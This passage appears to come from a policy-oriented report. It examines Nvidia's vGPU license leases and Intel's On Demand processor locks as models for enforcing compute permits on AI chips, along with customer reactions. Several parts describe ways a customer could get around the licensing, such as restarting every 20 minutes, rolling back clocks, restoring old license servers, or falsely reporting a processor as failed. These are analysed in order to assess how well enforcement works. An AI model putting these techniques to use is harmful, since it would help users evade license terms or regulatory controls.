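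The license server tracks leases by each machine's MAC address, the number that identifies a network adapter. By default it uses the first valid address it finds. If a machine crashes without returning its license and restarts with different network settings, the server may treat it as a new machine and lend it a second license. The administrator can prevent this by specifying which adapter's address to use.

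A MAC address is a much weaker identifier than Intel's Protected Processor Inventory Number, because a virtual machine's network adapter is software and its address is a setting that can be changed. This hardly matters for Nvidia's purpose, since a floating license is not tied to a particular machine. But a government that wanted to know which chip was running under which permit would need an identifier built into the chip.

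### Machines without a network, and clocks that disagree

An air-gapped network can have its own DLS instance, but some machines have no network at all. Since release 15.0, these machines have been able to use a node-locked license, a file that the administrator installs on the machine, instead of a license server. This is the part of Nvidia's system most similar to Intel's license file and to offline licensing for AI chips.

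Nvidia seems to have had some trouble combining node-locked licenses with AI Enterprise. In version 3.1.6 of the DLS, administrators could not generate a node-locked lease for one of the AI Enterprise license types, which Nvidia listed as a known issue. The current rules for vGPU for Compute allow either a networked or a node-locked license. Nvidia added a feature called "Direct Node-Locked License" in version 4.0.0 of the License System.

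Isolating a machine from the internet can break licensing in less obvious ways. NVIDIA's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* describes a failure on air-gapped Windows systems that lack root certificates, the public keys a computer uses to check other signatures. Windows normally gets them through updates. Without them, Nvidia's driver cannot verify timestamps and does not create the folder for the token. If the administrator creates the folder herself and puts the token in it, the machine still does not obtain a license. This can happen even when her university has paid for the license and the server is working, because the check depends on keys unrelated to vGPU.

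A license server also refuses a request if its clock and the virtual machine's clock differ by more than ten minutes, according to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*. This can happen without tampering, commonly because a computer fails to adjust its clock when daylight saving time begins or ends. Nvidia nevertheless regards the refusal as correct behavior, because a borrower could otherwise extend a lease by turning back the clock. In documentation updated in November 2026, Nvidia still lists the error among its known issues.

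Intel's meter avoids this problem because it does not use the date. But such a counter cannot enforce an expiry date by itself, because it stops whenever the machine is off. To make an AI chip's permit expire on a certain day, a designer would need a trustworthy clock in the chip or a regular supply of signed timestamps. Issuing an allowance of running time or work done is simpler.

### What happens without a license

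Nvidia has changed the penalties several times, and they differ between the graphics products and the compute product.

| Rules | At boot | After 20 minutes | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 8 | 3 frames per second, CUDA disabled, limited GPU resources | No change | No change |
| Release 16 | Full capability | 15 frames per second, CUDA slows down | 3 frames per second, CUDA calls fail, limited GPU resources |
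| Release 20, graphics products | Full capability | Performance falls | Performance falls further |
| vGPU for Compute, current rules | Full capability | Computation falls to an "idle level" | No further step listed |

In release 8, Nvidia restricted an unlicensed virtual GPU as soon as it started, but by release 16 the company had added a grace period. At 15 frames per second a desktop is unpleasant to use, and at 3 it is nearly unusable. The frame rate doesn't matter for AI work, however, which depends on CUDA. The limit on GPU resources in the last stage can also stop some applications from starting or running correctly.

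The release 20 guide keeps the same two points in time but does not give the frame rates or mention CUDA among the penalties. Nvidia probably still limits frame rates and disables CUDA. Its help page *About GRID Licensing Reference* still lists the cap of 3 frames per second and the loss of CUDA. *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026), part of Nvidia's release 20 documentation, explains that the graphics benchmark Luxmark crashes on an unlicensed machine because CUDA is disabled, and gives the problem's status as "Not an NVIDIA bug". However, neither page mentions a grace period for CUDA, and both might contain wording left over from the older rules.

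For compute, Nvidia's current rules are stricter at first than those of release 16. An unlicensed release 16 machine could use CUDA for a day, though slowly after the first 20 minutes. Under the current rules for vGPU for Compute, an unlicensed machine drops to an "idle level" after 20 minutes and stays there until it gets a license. Nvidia does not give a number for this level, but the phrase suggests that programs can still run, only too slowly to be useful.

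A machine that had a license and then lost contact with the server gets much longer, seven days by default with a CLS instance or a period the administrator sets with a DLS instance. Nvidia evidently considers a machine that has never had a license more suspicious than one that has lost its connection.

In either case, the virtual GPU returns to full capability as soon as the machine acquires a license, although users may have to restart programs that they opened while it was slow. A commercial vendor has good reason to be this lenient, because most of its customers have paid and a missing license is more likely to result from a network fault than from theft. An authority that issued compute permits could not assume the same about a machine without a permit, and might prefer something like the rules of release 8, which restricted the virtual GPU until the machine acquired a license.

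### A machine that cannot find its server

Suppose a virtual machine in the physics department starts at 9:00 on Monday morning. It has a C-series virtual GPU, and a researcher has set it to begin a training job that needs ten hours at full speed. The machine cannot reach the license server because somebody changed a firewall rule overnight.

At 9:00 the driver loads, the virtual GPU runs normally and the training job starts. In the background, the machine requests a license, gets no answer, records the failure in the system log and keeps trying. In Nvidia's sample log of a similar failure, the attempts are 12 to 18 seconds apart, so the researcher's log could contain dozens of these messages by 9:15. On Windows she would also see a pop-up window, but this machine runs Linux and she is not reading the log.

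At 9:20, with the job about 3 percent done, the grace period ends and computation falls to the idle level. The job might not crash, and a researcher who glances at the screen could easily think her own code is slow.

At 10:00, 11:00 and noon, the log grows longer but nothing else changes. At full speed the job would be 30 percent done by noon, but it is not much beyond 3 percent. At 2:00 p.m. the researcher complains. An administrator runs `nvidia-smi`, Nvidia's status tool, inside the virtual machine and finds that it is unlicensed. By 3:00 he has corrected the firewall rule. The next license request succeeds, the virtual GPU returns to full capability, and the job can continue, perhaps after a restart. It will finish at about 12:30 a.m. at the earliest, instead of 7:00 p.m.

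If nobody had noticed, the machine would have stayed at the idle level all night, and Nvidia's current rules list no harsher penalty for Tuesday morning. On a graphics workstation under release 16, the display would have been limited to 15 frames per second from 9:20 on Monday, and CUDA programs would have run slowly. At 9:00 on Tuesday, CUDA calls would have begun to fail and the display would have dropped to 3 frames per second.

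The researcher lost more than five and a half hours to the firewall error, although her university had paid for everything she was using. The same mistake would be far more expensive on an AI cluster of several thousand chips. For an honest user, a slowdown can be worse than a refusal. If the machine had refused to start the job at 9:00, the researcher would have called the administrator five hours earlier.

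### Licenses that only a contract enforces

Nvidia divides enforcement between software and contract as follows:

| What the customer runs | License required | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A-series virtual GPU | vApps | Software for one user, contract for the others |
| B-series virtual GPU | vPC or vWS | Software |
| Q-series virtual GPU | vWS | Software |
| C-series virtual GPU | vGPU for Compute | Software |
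| Professional graphics on a physical GPU | vWS | Software |
| PC applications on a physical GPU | vApps | Contract only |
| Microsoft RemoteFX vGPU, an older way of sharing a GPU | vPC | Contract only |

In the contract-only cases, the machine never borrows a license from a license server, so a customer with only such cases does not need to set up a server. `nvidia-smi` still shows the product as licensed.

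A detail in the Linux settings may explain why. An administrator chooses the license for a physical GPU by entering a number in a configuration file. The guide gives 0 as the number for vApps, while a comment in Nvidia's template for this file describes 0 as "for unlicensed state". If both are accurate, a physical GPU running PC applications under a vApps license is in the same state as one with no license, and the software has nothing to switch on for a paying customer. Nvidia withholds the workstation features, such as support for several high-resolution displays, and checks for a license when someone wants to use them.

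This makes business sense because Nvidia can save its technical enforcement for the more valuable features and rely on legal enforcement for the rest. But an inspector could not tell from the word "licensed" in such a status report whether the customer was complying. The inspector would have to compare the number of users with the purchase records.

### Where the check runs

As far as Nvidia's documents show, most of the licensing work happens inside the virtual machine. On Linux, a background program called `nvidia-gridd` handles it. If a faulty driver upgrade leaves this program missing, licensing fails and the status tool shows "N/A" for both the license and the driver version, according to NVIDIA's *After an upgrade of the Linux graphics driver from an RPM package* (2026). The administrator then has to reinstall the driver. On Windows, the equivalent service also comes with the graphics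 driver, and an administrator can edit its settings in the Windows registry.

Nvidia does not explain which component enforces the slowdown. The driver in the virtual machine could cap the frame rate on its own. Limiting a virtual GPU's resources might involve Nvidia's software on the hypervisor, which creates the virtual GPUs, or firmware on the physical chip. The difference matters for security because a customer who rents a virtual machine from a cloud company controls the driver but usually not the hypervisor or the firmware. A customer who owns the server also controls the hypervisor.

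Intel put the decisive check in the processor, so an owner gains nothing by rewriting the driver. Nvidia's licensing program runs on a machine that the customer administers, where it requests the lease, keeps it current and reports its status. Such software is generally easier to tamper with than a check inside a chip.

In exchange, Nvidia gets flexibility. It replaced the immediate restriction of release 8 with a grace period by publishing new software, and it has set separate penalties for the compute product. It can also license GPUs it sold before it thought of the product. Intel could update firmware too, but it had to design the lock, the processor's identity and the protected memory into each Xeon before manufacturing it. Similarly, a compute permit checked in the chip could not be added to the millions of AI chips already in data centers unless they happened to contain suitable parts.

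The two systems also differ in what an outsider can verify. Nvidia's customers check a license by running `nvidia-smi` inside the virtual machine, and its report lacks the hardware signature that Intel's attestation provides. The license server also records the leases, but it identifies virtual machines by their MAC addresses. A regulator could not determine from either source which physical chips were running.

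## Ending permission: expiry, refusal and outages

A vendor or government that wants a machine to stop computing can't always just cancel its license. Permission can end in four ways:

- Revocation: the issuer sends a message that cancels a permission early. The machine has to receive the message and act on it.
- Expiry: the permission has an end date or a limit, and the machine stops when it gets there, without hearing from anyone.
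- Refusal to renew: the issuer declines to grant the next permission. This has no effect until the current one expires.
- Return: the user gives the permission back, usually so that another machine can have it.

Revocation is the fastest way to end a cooperative user's permission, but an uncooperative user can block it by unplugging the network cable. Refusing to renew works on both, as long as the permission expires.

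| | Activated Intel Xeon | Nvidia lease | Nvidia node-locked license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | None documented | The administrator can cancel the lease on the server, with no documented message to the machine | Same as for a lease |
| Expiry | No date in the published format | After minutes or days | When the customer's purchase expires |
| Refusal to renew | Nothing to renew | Yes | Yes, once the purchase has expired |
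| Return | Only a transfer to a replacement processor | At shutdown | At an orderly shutdown |

### Intel activations have no documented end

Under the activation model, customers paid once and kept the feature, which Tom's Hardware describes as permanent activation. In the interface Intel documents, licenses have no expiry date, no command removes them, and no "downgrade" license reverses an upgrade. Intel therefore has no documented way to switch a feature off once a processor has accepted the CAP.

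Two details in the license format suggest that Intel might have had an undocumented way to end a license. Each license has a bit named "License Valid", which implies that a processor can hold a license it no longer accepts, but Intel doesn't explain what would clear the bit. The processor also stores a single hash of the server maker's key, with a revision number, for all its licenses. If a later certificate replaced that key and the processor rechecked its old licenses against the new key, they would fail. But somebody with access to the server would have to install the new certificate, and an owner who wanted to keep the feature could refuse.

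A consumption provider that owns and runs the server can end permission more simply, by no longer renting it to the customer. PhoenixNAP, for example, rents out physical servers. Its control comes from possessing the machine, so it would work equally well if the processor had no licensing system.

Lenovo's procedure for moving features to a replacement processor doesn't remove the activation from the old one. That is reasonable if the old processor has failed, but the procedure doesn't require proof that it has. A customer could perhaps report a working processor as defective and end up with two activated processors for the price of one. Lenovo might notice if it later received a state report from the old processor, but sending one is optional. For Intel this was a small risk to revenue. If an authority replaced compute permits in the same way, each false report of a failure could add another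 working AI chip.

Neither Intel's interface documents nor Lenovo's manual covers resale. The license names the processor, not its owner, and is stored in the processor's memory, so the feature should still work after a sale. It is unclear from these documents whether the new owner has a contractual right to use it.

Intel's apparent withdrawal from On Demand should not affect features that are already active, since the processor never has to contact Intel. A replacement processor would need new keys from Lenovo's website, and Lenovo does not promise in its manual how long it will supply them. If it stopped, a customer would lose each feature when the processor holding it failed.

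### What an administrator or Nvidia can recall

Nvidia's leases expire, and the customer's administrator controls how soon by setting a default, minimum and maximum length. The maximum overrides any longer period that a virtual machine requests. The one-day default comes from release 16 of the vGPU software, and Nvidia's newer guide to the license server uses one day only as an example.

The administrator can stop a machine from renewing by disabling the whole server or the pool of licenses that the machine draws on. She can also shut out a smaller group by deleting a condition for receiving licenses that their client configuration tokens name. Requests that rely on that condition alone will then fail. The server can therefore refuse a machine before its 12-year token expires.

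She can also force the release of an unexpired lease. Nvidia offers this for virtual machines that somebody deleted without shutting them down, which otherwise keep holding a license. The command frees the license on the server, but Nvidia does not describe any message that tells the machine to stop. A machine that was still running would probably not detect the release until it next tried to renew, and might then borrow another license.

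Nvidia caps individual forced releases at 10 percent of the server's licenses per day and allows five bulk releases before the administrator needs a reset through Nvidia's portal. These limits make sense if a released machine can keep running for a while, because a customer could otherwise keep releasing leases and lending the same licenses to more machines. Oddly, Nvidia doesn't limit forced releases of node-locked licenses, even though a machine without a network is the least likely to receive notice that its license is gone.

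All these controls belong to the customer. Nvidia hosts the CLS instances, so it should be able to refuse renewals there, but its guide does not describe a procedure for doing so against a customer's wishes. Nvidia has no connection to DLS instances, so its portal cannot detect whether machines are borrowing from an allocation there. The portal therefore allows a customer to detach an allocation from a DLS instance while machines are borrowing from it, but prevents this for a CLS instance.

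If a DLS instance breaks down, the customer can delete its entry on the portal and get the licenses back for use elsewhere. A dishonest customer could do this with an instance that still worked. The old instance would presumably keep lending licenses from the file it already had, while a new one lent the same licenses.

The three-year limit on allocation files, which runs from the date of download, would eventually stop this. Nvidia introduced it with version 3.4 of the license system as a "security policy enhancement". Nvidia tells anyone moving to release 18 or later of the vGPU software to upgrade the DLS and update the file first, which puts some pressure on customers with older files to accept the limit. A customer that never needed newer software would be under much less pressure.

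### Leases stranded on deleted machines

According to the *GRID Licensing User Guide*, Nvidia's earlier license server also lent each machine a license at startup and took it back at shutdown. A machine that disappeared without shutting down did not return its license. In *Is it possible to remove a licensed client*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer complained that deleted virtual desktops were still occupying licenses. The replies said the default lease was seven days and confirmed that nobody could delete an individual client from the server. The server software, which came from Flexera, had a "Drop Client" option in an older version but no longer did.

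This could be expensive for a customer that created fresh desktops every morning. With 100 users and no orderly shutdowns, seven-day leases would tie up 700 licenses by the end of a week. The suggested workaround was to request a shorter lease through a setting on the virtual machine, but this had to happen before anyone deleted the machine, and customers usually noticed the problem too late. A later reply in the thread gave the default lease as 24 hours.

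Besides forced releases, the current system has a "lease sweeper" that reclaims stranded leases automatically. For desktops that reuse network addresses or host names, the administrator can switch on a check that recognizes a returning machine and clears its old lease before granting a new one. With one-day leases, a stranded license also becomes available again within a day without intervention.

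The server could not distinguish a deleted machine from one that had temporarily lost its network connection. It left the license assigned in both cases, because reclaiming it too early might have interrupted somebody's work. The same caution determines how long a customer could continue after Nvidia decided to cut them off.

### How long a customer could go on computing

The table below gives the longest delay between a vendor's decision to stop a customer and the lock taking effect. It assumes that the vendor decides just after the customer has renewed a lease, and that the customer ignores all requests to stop but does not break the lock.

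| Permission | Arithmetic | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| CLS lease of one day, machine stays connected | 1 day | 1 day |
| CLS lease of one day, customer disconnects the machine | 1 day + 7 days of grace | 8 days |
| CLS lease of seven days, customer disconnects the machine | 7 days + 7 days of grace | 14 days |
| DLS file downloaded the day before | 3 × 365 days − 1 day + a final lease of 1 day | 1,095 days |
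| Installed node-locked file, one-year subscription that began the day before | 365 days − 1 day | 364 days |
| Installed node-locked file, perpetual license | No end date | No limit |
| Activated Xeon | No end date | Life of the processor |

The two rows with a disconnected machine use Nvidia's default grace period for compute products, counted from the end of the lease. If Nvidia counts it from the last contact with the server, the delay in both rows is seven days. The DLS row leaves out leap days and any grace period, which the customer chooses for a DLS instance. It also assumes that the customer's purchase lasts at least three years and that the server can grant one more lease on the file's last day.

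Once installed, a node-locked license works until the customer's purchase expires, and the administrator cannot choose an earlier date. She must install the license file by a separate deadline, which keeps unused files from staying valid indefinitely. The deadline is one year by default, but she can choose another date up to the end of 2105. Nvidia sells some products by fixed-term subscription and others with a perpetual license, which the customer may keep using after its support services end, according to Nvidia's license terms. A node-locked file for a perpetual license would presumably never expire.

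The table also omits the 20 minutes at full speed that an unlicensed virtual GPU gets after each start. A customer could train a model at full speed by saving its work and restarting the machine every 20 minutes. This would be inconvenient, but Nvidia's documentation does not mention any limit on the number of restarts.

Only the CLS leases would let a vendor stop an unwilling customer within two weeks. With the same product, the delay is about three years if the customer runs the license server, because Nvidia has in effect approved three years of leases in advance. A government that issued permits through servers in other people's data centers would face the same delay unless it made the license files expire much sooner.

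Even the three-year figure depends on a clock in the customer's building. Nvidia tells customers to keep the license server's clock accurate, but a customer who turned back that clock and the virtual machine's by the same amount would still pass the check that the two agree to within ten minutes. Nvidia may have other protections that it does not describe.

A customer might also restore an old copy of the entire license server. When a copy is restored after a failed upgrade, the system stops creating client configuration tokens until the administrator fetches a reset token from the portal. Nvidia does not say that the system also stops lending licenses, and machines that already have a configuration token don't need a new one.

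### When a lawful user loses service

Paying customers more often worry that a lock will close by mistake. A license server can crash or run out of disk space, a network can fail, and a clock can be wrong. People can also cause outages. For example, an administrator has to disable the server to create a new pool of licenses, and it lends none until she enables it again. She might also forget when a license expires, and Nvidia emails her beforehand only if she has set up the alert.

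The main protection for customers with their own license servers is a failover cluster of up to nine DLS instances. One instance, the primary, lends licenses while the others wait, and it constantly sends them its record of current leases. If the primary fails, the waiting instance that has been running longest takes over, and the failed one rejoins as a backup after repair.

A monitoring program on each instance determines when to switch by checking for unresponsive services or databases, shortages of memory, processor time or disk space, and too many failed license requests. The last check can catch a server that appears healthy but refuses every license request. The backups also check whether the primary is running.

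If a cluster has only two instances and one fails, the customer depends on the other until somebody repairs the failed one. The customer cannot add one of Nvidia's cloud instances to the cluster as a backup. Adding servers also doesn't help a virtual machine whose own clock is wrong or whose network connection is down.

Nvidia also favors continued service in smaller ways. When all the licenses are in use, the server can lend a few more for a limited time under an overage allowance. Nvidia gives the example of 10 extra licenses on top of 100. When free disk space falls below one gigabyte, the server deletes its lease history and event records so that it can keep lending. A business would probably accept this, but an inspector would object because an operator could destroy the evidence of past use by filling the disk.

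### Longer tolerance means a later cutoff

A cluster makes the service more reliable without lengthening any lease. Protection against a lost network connection, however, works by letting the machine run without contacting the service.

A machine tries to renew its lease well before the lease expires. In Nvidia's example, a one-day lease has a renewal period of 20 percent, so the machine tries to renew every 4.8 hours. If the network fails just before an attempt, the machine still has 19.2 hours left, which is the longest outage it is certain to get through without its lease expiring. If the issuer decides to stop the machine just after a renewal, the issuer has to wait the full 24 hours.

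For a lease of length L, a renewal period r (as a fraction of the lease) and a grace period G after the lease expires:

- longest outage the machine is certain to survive = (1 − r) × L + G
- longest delay before a cutoff takes effect = L + G

With a renewal period of 20 percent, this gives:

| Lease | Grace period | Outage certain to survive | Longest cutoff delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
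| 1 day | None | 19.2 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | None | 5.6 days | 7 days |
| 1 day | 7 days | 7.8 days | 8 days |

The gap between the two results is r × L, so the issuer can narrow it by having machines renew more often. A machine with a one-day lease that renewed every hour would be certain to survive a 23-hour outage. But the cutoff delay can never be shorter than the outage the machine can survive.

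Treating a refusal differently from silence would not remove this trade-off. The machine could stop at once if the server refused, and use its grace period only if the server did not answer. That would stop a customer who left the machine connected, but one who expected a refusal would disconnect it first, and the machine cannot tell an unplugged cable from a broken one. If a data center needs to keep working through a three-day loss of its connection, its permits must allow at least three days without contact, and an operator who cuts the connection on purpose gets those three days as well.

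## How customers and developers reacted

### An upgrade card for a cheap Pentium

Intel had sold locked processor features before On Demand. Around 2010 it offered the Upgrade Service for a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6951 (Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* calls it the G6950). According to PC Perspective's *Software Defined Silicon Rides Again, Meet Intel On Demand* (2022), buyers paid $50 for a card with a code. The code let the processor's two cores run four threads (streams of instructions) and gave them 4 megabytes of L3 cache, a fast memory on the chip.

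The card was poor value. Another Intel processor, the Core i3-530, had nearly the same specifications and cost only $15 to $20 more than the Pentium, so buying the Pentium and then the card cost $30 to $35 more than buying the Core i3 at the start. The card could only appeal to people who already owned the Pentium and did not want to replace it.

Intel's earlier upgrade service "didn't last long" and never reached Linux, according to TechSpot's *Intel prepares feature to allow software-based processor upgrades*. When news of Software Defined Silicon came out in 2021, a Tom's Hardware reader remembered the earlier service as a "PR nightmare". He also remembered it as a $100 upgrade for laptops, so his memory of the details may be unreliable.

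### The Linux review

Intel first showed its plans for the Xeon in a Linux driver for Software Defined Silicon, submitted on September 24, 2021 (Box (2021), in *[PATCH 1/2] Documentation*). The patch did not name any features that Intel meant to sell.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, replied within nine hours. He mainly worried that the driver did not check for the right hardware. He warned that it would attach itself to any computer it was loaded on, "a very dangerous thing". Box answered that Linux would load it only when the matching device was present. Kroah-Hartman pointed out that an administrator could still load it by hand or build it into the kernel. He also found that the driver notified other programs of its device before it had finished setting up the files they would need.

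He suggested moving the driver to the auxiliary bus, a part of Linux for components that belong to a larger device. Intel had followed his suggestion by December, and had also swapped a single device that accepted commands for the folder of files that administrators later used. The main source file shrank from 676 lines to 571.

Kroah-Hartman also objected to the new files, which he called "crazy" and suspected of containing buffer overflows. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold, and attackers can sometimes use one to take over a computer. On November 21, Box agreed with the concern and offered to submit Intel's tests, but he planned to publish the tool that would use the files only once the driver was ready. The next day, Kroah-Hartman asked why Intel wanted Linux to accept a driver that wasn't ready (Greg KH, 2021, *Re*). Box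 promised the same day to submit the tool with the tests (Box, 2021, *Re*).

The exchange of December 8, in the thread that begins with Box (2021), in *[PATCH RESEND V2 1/6] PCI*, took a little over two hours. Kroah-Hartman followed the link in the patch to Intel's page on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found no code there. Box said the page held only documentation so far, but that he had added a sample program to the patches. Kroah-Hartman asked whether the sample was "real" and whether Intel would use it. Box said the program could install real certificates on a production system. Kroah-Hartman told him to move it to the kernel's folder for tools "and be done with it".

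He also wanted Intel to put its documentation in the kernel, since the patch relied on "some random external web link that could go away at any moment". Box replied that linking had been easier because the documentation described the hardware and was not specific to Linux, but he was willing to add a copy.

Intel followed most of this advice. When Box resubmitted the driver in February 2022, the tool was in the tools folder and the tests were included. One test tried to install a 1,017-byte file, one byte over the limit, to confirm that the driver would reject it. But the kernel's documentation still relied on a GitHub repository for the layout of the processor's registers, and Intel archived that repository less than four years later.

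In these exchanges Kroah-Hartman wanted a driver that was safe, tested and open to inspection. He did not object to selling processor features by license. Another developer, Keith Busch, made only one comment on the December version of the licensing driver. He suggested that "folder" should perhaps be "directory", and Intel changed the word.

Some people outside the review wanted Linux to reject the idea itself. In *It seems Intel wants to revive Intel Upgrade Service*, on a forum of the hardware site AnandTech, moinmoin called it a worrying precedent and hoped that Linux would keep the driver out. A column linked from Slashdot's *Intel's mystery Linux muckabout is a dangerous ploy at a dangerous time* criticized Intel for refusing to discuss Software Defined Silicon even though it had just submitted code for it.

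The maintainers accepted the driver anyway. Hans de Goede, who maintained this part of the kernel, replied to Box's *[PATCH V6 0/3] Intel Software Defined Silicon* that he planned to include the driver in Linux 5.18, and thanked Box for taking the feedback into account. Torvalds then added it to the kernel in *Merge tag 'platform-drivers-x86-v5.18-1'*. According to Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features*, Linux 6.2 added the new name, Intel On Demand, and support for metering.

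Linux developers did not appear to object to a driver that only passed signed files to a lock inside the processor. Their acceptance suggests that a chip maker can get such a driver into Linux if the code is good enough, but it is not evidence that server customers liked On Demand.

### Intel's case for On Demand

Intel announced On Demand in November 2022, shortly before it released the first Xeons that supported it. PC Perspective joked that Intel must be hoping businesses had forgotten the Pentium. But Intel had a better argument for paid upgrades on servers than on cheap desktop computers.

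In 2021, Tom's Hardware expected On Demand to let a company that kept a server for years buy the configuration it needed at first and add features when it changed how it used the server. Intel would benefit too, because a customer who needed one more feature would have less reason to buy its next server with processors from AMD, Intel's main rival. TechSpot reported Intel's claim that customers had asked for this flexibility, and remarked that it would be interesting to hear from some of them.

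According to Killian, Intel also argued that businesses could move costs from capital expenditure (money spent up front on equipment) to operating expenditure (the regular cost of running things). This argument suits the consumption model but is less convincing for a one-time activation, which is a later purchase.

On Demand might also have reduced the number of processor models that companies had to order and stock. This argument came up in *Comments on "Thoughts on software-defined silicon"* (2022), a discussion among readers of the Linux news site LWN. One reader imagined buying a midrange Intel desktop processor and later paying only the difference in price to turn it into the top model, instead of buying a second processor and selling the first on eBay.

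Readers also gave examples of similar arrangements that had worked. One said that HPE's GreenLake service installed more hardware than a customer had ordered and activated the extra hardware for a fee. Another had worked for a company that leased an IBM mainframe decades earlier. When the company paid a higher monthly fee for more memory, somebody came and moved a jumper, a small connector on the circuit board. He did not mind because his employer was renting the machine. On Demand customers who made a one-time purchase, by contrast, owned their machines.

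### The objections

Most of the detailed complaints come from anonymous readers of technology websites, who may never have bought a Xeon. Their arguments are useful, but the complaints cannot show how many customers agreed.

According to Tom's Hardware, people who work with servers were mainly concerned that the accelerators were already inside the processors. Intel seemed to be charging for them twice, once in the price of the chip and again for activation. One LWN reader called the second payment a "ransom".

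Whether customers really paid twice depends on what Intel would have charged without the lock. Suppose a processor costs $200 to make and a hundred customers are interested. Some need the accelerators and would pay up to $3,000. The others would pay up to $1,000, with or without accelerators. The table shows the vendor's profit:

| | 40 customers need accelerators | 10 customers need accelerators |
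|---|---|---|
| One price of $1,000, no lock | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| One price of $3,000, no lock | $112,000 | $28,000 |
| $1,000, plus $2,000 to unlock | $160,000 | $100,000 |

If 40 of 100 customers need accelerators, a vendor without a lock earns the most by charging $3,000, which leaves the other 60 without a processor. The lock lets those 60 buy one for $1,000, and nobody pays more than before. If only ten customers need accelerators, a vendor without a lock would charge everyone $1,000. The lock then makes those ten pay $2,000 more each, so their complaint is justified.

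A vendor can also disable the accelerators permanently in a cheaper model, and Intel had long sold processors with different features this way. One Tom's Hardware reader thought the critics were in effect asking for their disabled features to stay disabled. He had a point, since a customer can't upgrade a permanently limited processor at any price.

The example also leaves out a cost. Accelerators take up space on the silicon, as an LWN reader pointed out, so the manufacturer gets fewer processors from each wafer. Customers who never activate the accelerators may still pay part of that cost. Intel did not publish prices for On Demand, so outsiders could not tell whether the locked processors were cheap enough to make up for it.

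Several LWN readers feared that Intel would move from selling features to renting them. One imagined paying $5 a month for a fast processor that would slow down when the payments stopped. Another worried that a used processor might be worth nothing if its features disappeared. The documented one-time activation had no expiry date, but the readers were writing months before the launch, when Intel had not yet explained its terms.

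The risk that Intel would lose interest proved more realistic. After the withdrawal, Killian hoped somebody would find a "jailbreak", a way around the lock, so that owners could unlock their processors once Intel stopped supporting the service. This suggests that he did not know of one, but it is only weak evidence that the lock had held, because few people may have tried to break it.

LWN readers disagreed about how much work the licenses would add for administrators. One guessed correctly that Intel would have to tie each license to one processor, and complained that administrators would have to track the certificates as well as the chips. Another replied that administrators already tracked licenses for network switches and management controllers, and that processors rarely leave their servers. Lenovo's procedure supports both points, since it required a separate key for each processor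 but used a website where Lenovo already sold licenses for other parts.

In 2021, a reader of Tom's Hardware predicted that Intel's scheme would drive its customers to AMD. Another quoted an earlier Tom's Hardware article that praised AMD for "offering unrestricted feature sets on all of its processors". AMD charged more for extra cores or higher speed, but usually didn't restrict other features. A customer who disliked On Demand could therefore buy from AMD instead, if AMD's processors could do the job.

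But AMD's processors could have restrictions too. One LWN reader was more worried about Lenovo, which used a feature of AMD's chips to lock processors to Lenovo circuit boards. A locked processor would be almost worthless to anyone with another make of computer.

One LWN commenter had worked for a hardware company that also unlocked features with signed certificates. With each new generation of hardware, the manufacturers that built it into their own products negotiated until the company included the features in the price. End users never had to install a certificate, and the lock mainly gave salespeople something to concede in negotiations. If Intel's largest customers bargained in the same way, On Demand could have earned very little even though the technology worked. Buyers of AI chips are often large enough to do this too, but they could not negotiate away a legally required permit.

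### How On Demand ended

Intel archived the GitHub repository for On Demand on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot. Archiving makes a repository read-only, so anyone can still read and copy the code, but Intel no longer updates it there. Phoronix noticed the change, and other technology sites took up its report in February 2026.

Tom's Hardware, citing Phoronix, reported that by then Intel had also removed most of the On Demand documents from its website, though some old PDFs remained. Killian added that Intel's newer Xeon 6 and 600-series processors do not have On Demand.

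These changes make it very likely that Intel has given up the program, but they don't show why. Killian wrote that its unpopularity was "likely" the reason, and TechSpot wrote that Intel now appeared to acknowledge how unpopular it was. Both inferred this from the withdrawal and the earlier criticism. Neither they nor Tom's Hardware quoted an explanation from Intel.

The timing suggests that public criticism alone was not enough to stop Software Defined Silicon. People compared it to the failed Pentium upgrade as soon as they heard of it in 2021. Intel launched it anyway, extended it to the next generation of Xeons with an additional feature, and was still improving the driver in April 2024.

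Poor sales would fit the timing better. But Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether On Demand was ever widely adopted, and none of the three articles gives the number of licenses Intel sold. Poor sales could also have several causes. Customers may have resented the lock, or wanted the accelerators but not the paperwork. Or they may have had no use for the accelerators, in which case an unlocked version would not have sold any better. TechSpot suggests another explanation, that Intel has become more interested in making money from AI accelerators.

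If customers rejected the lock itself, makers of AI chips would have good reason to expect resistance to compute permits. If customers didn't need the accelerators, their response to On Demand is weak evidence of how they would react to a lock on a chip they needed badly. In either case, the withdrawal was a commercial decision and does not show that the processor failed to enforce its licenses.

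### Why Nvidia's licensing has lasted

In the comments on the Tom's Hardware article about Intel's withdrawal, one reader wrote "Even Jensen is not doing it", referring to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Another reader pointed out that Nvidia uses license servers for virtual GPUs. Evidently, a person can follow the chip industry closely enough to comment on Intel's locks without knowing about Nvidia's.

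Nvidia's customers have complained, as in the dispute over licenses that stayed assigned to deleted virtual desktops. But the customers in that forum thread accepted that they needed licenses and wanted the server to release them. They did not dispute Nvidia's right to charge for something their GPUs could already do.

This is odd at first, because Nvidia's lock can be much harsher than Intel's. Several explanations are plausible.

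One possible reason customers accept Nvidia's vGPU license is that they have no good substitute for its GPUs. Many AI programs depend on CUDA, so switching to another company's GPUs would mean rewriting or at least retesting software. This helps explain why customers keep buying Nvidia's GPUs, but it does not fully explain why they accept the license. Customers who only want to run CUDA are the most likely to resent the license, and they can often avoid it by using the GPU directly on a server without virtual machines.

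Nvidia customers who need virtual machines have less choice than those who don't, but they get more for their money than Intel's customers did. Nvidia supplies the software that divides a GPU among virtual machines and keeps releasing new versions. An Intel customer who paid for an activation mostly got permission to use circuits already in the processor. Regular payments are easier to justify for software that needs maintenance.

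This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because Intel also had to write drivers for its accelerators, and Nvidia's software slows down a physical GPU that the customer has already bought. Nvidia may owe some of its success to presentation. It sells a software product whose license also controls hardware, whereas Intel told customers that their processors contained features they had not paid for.

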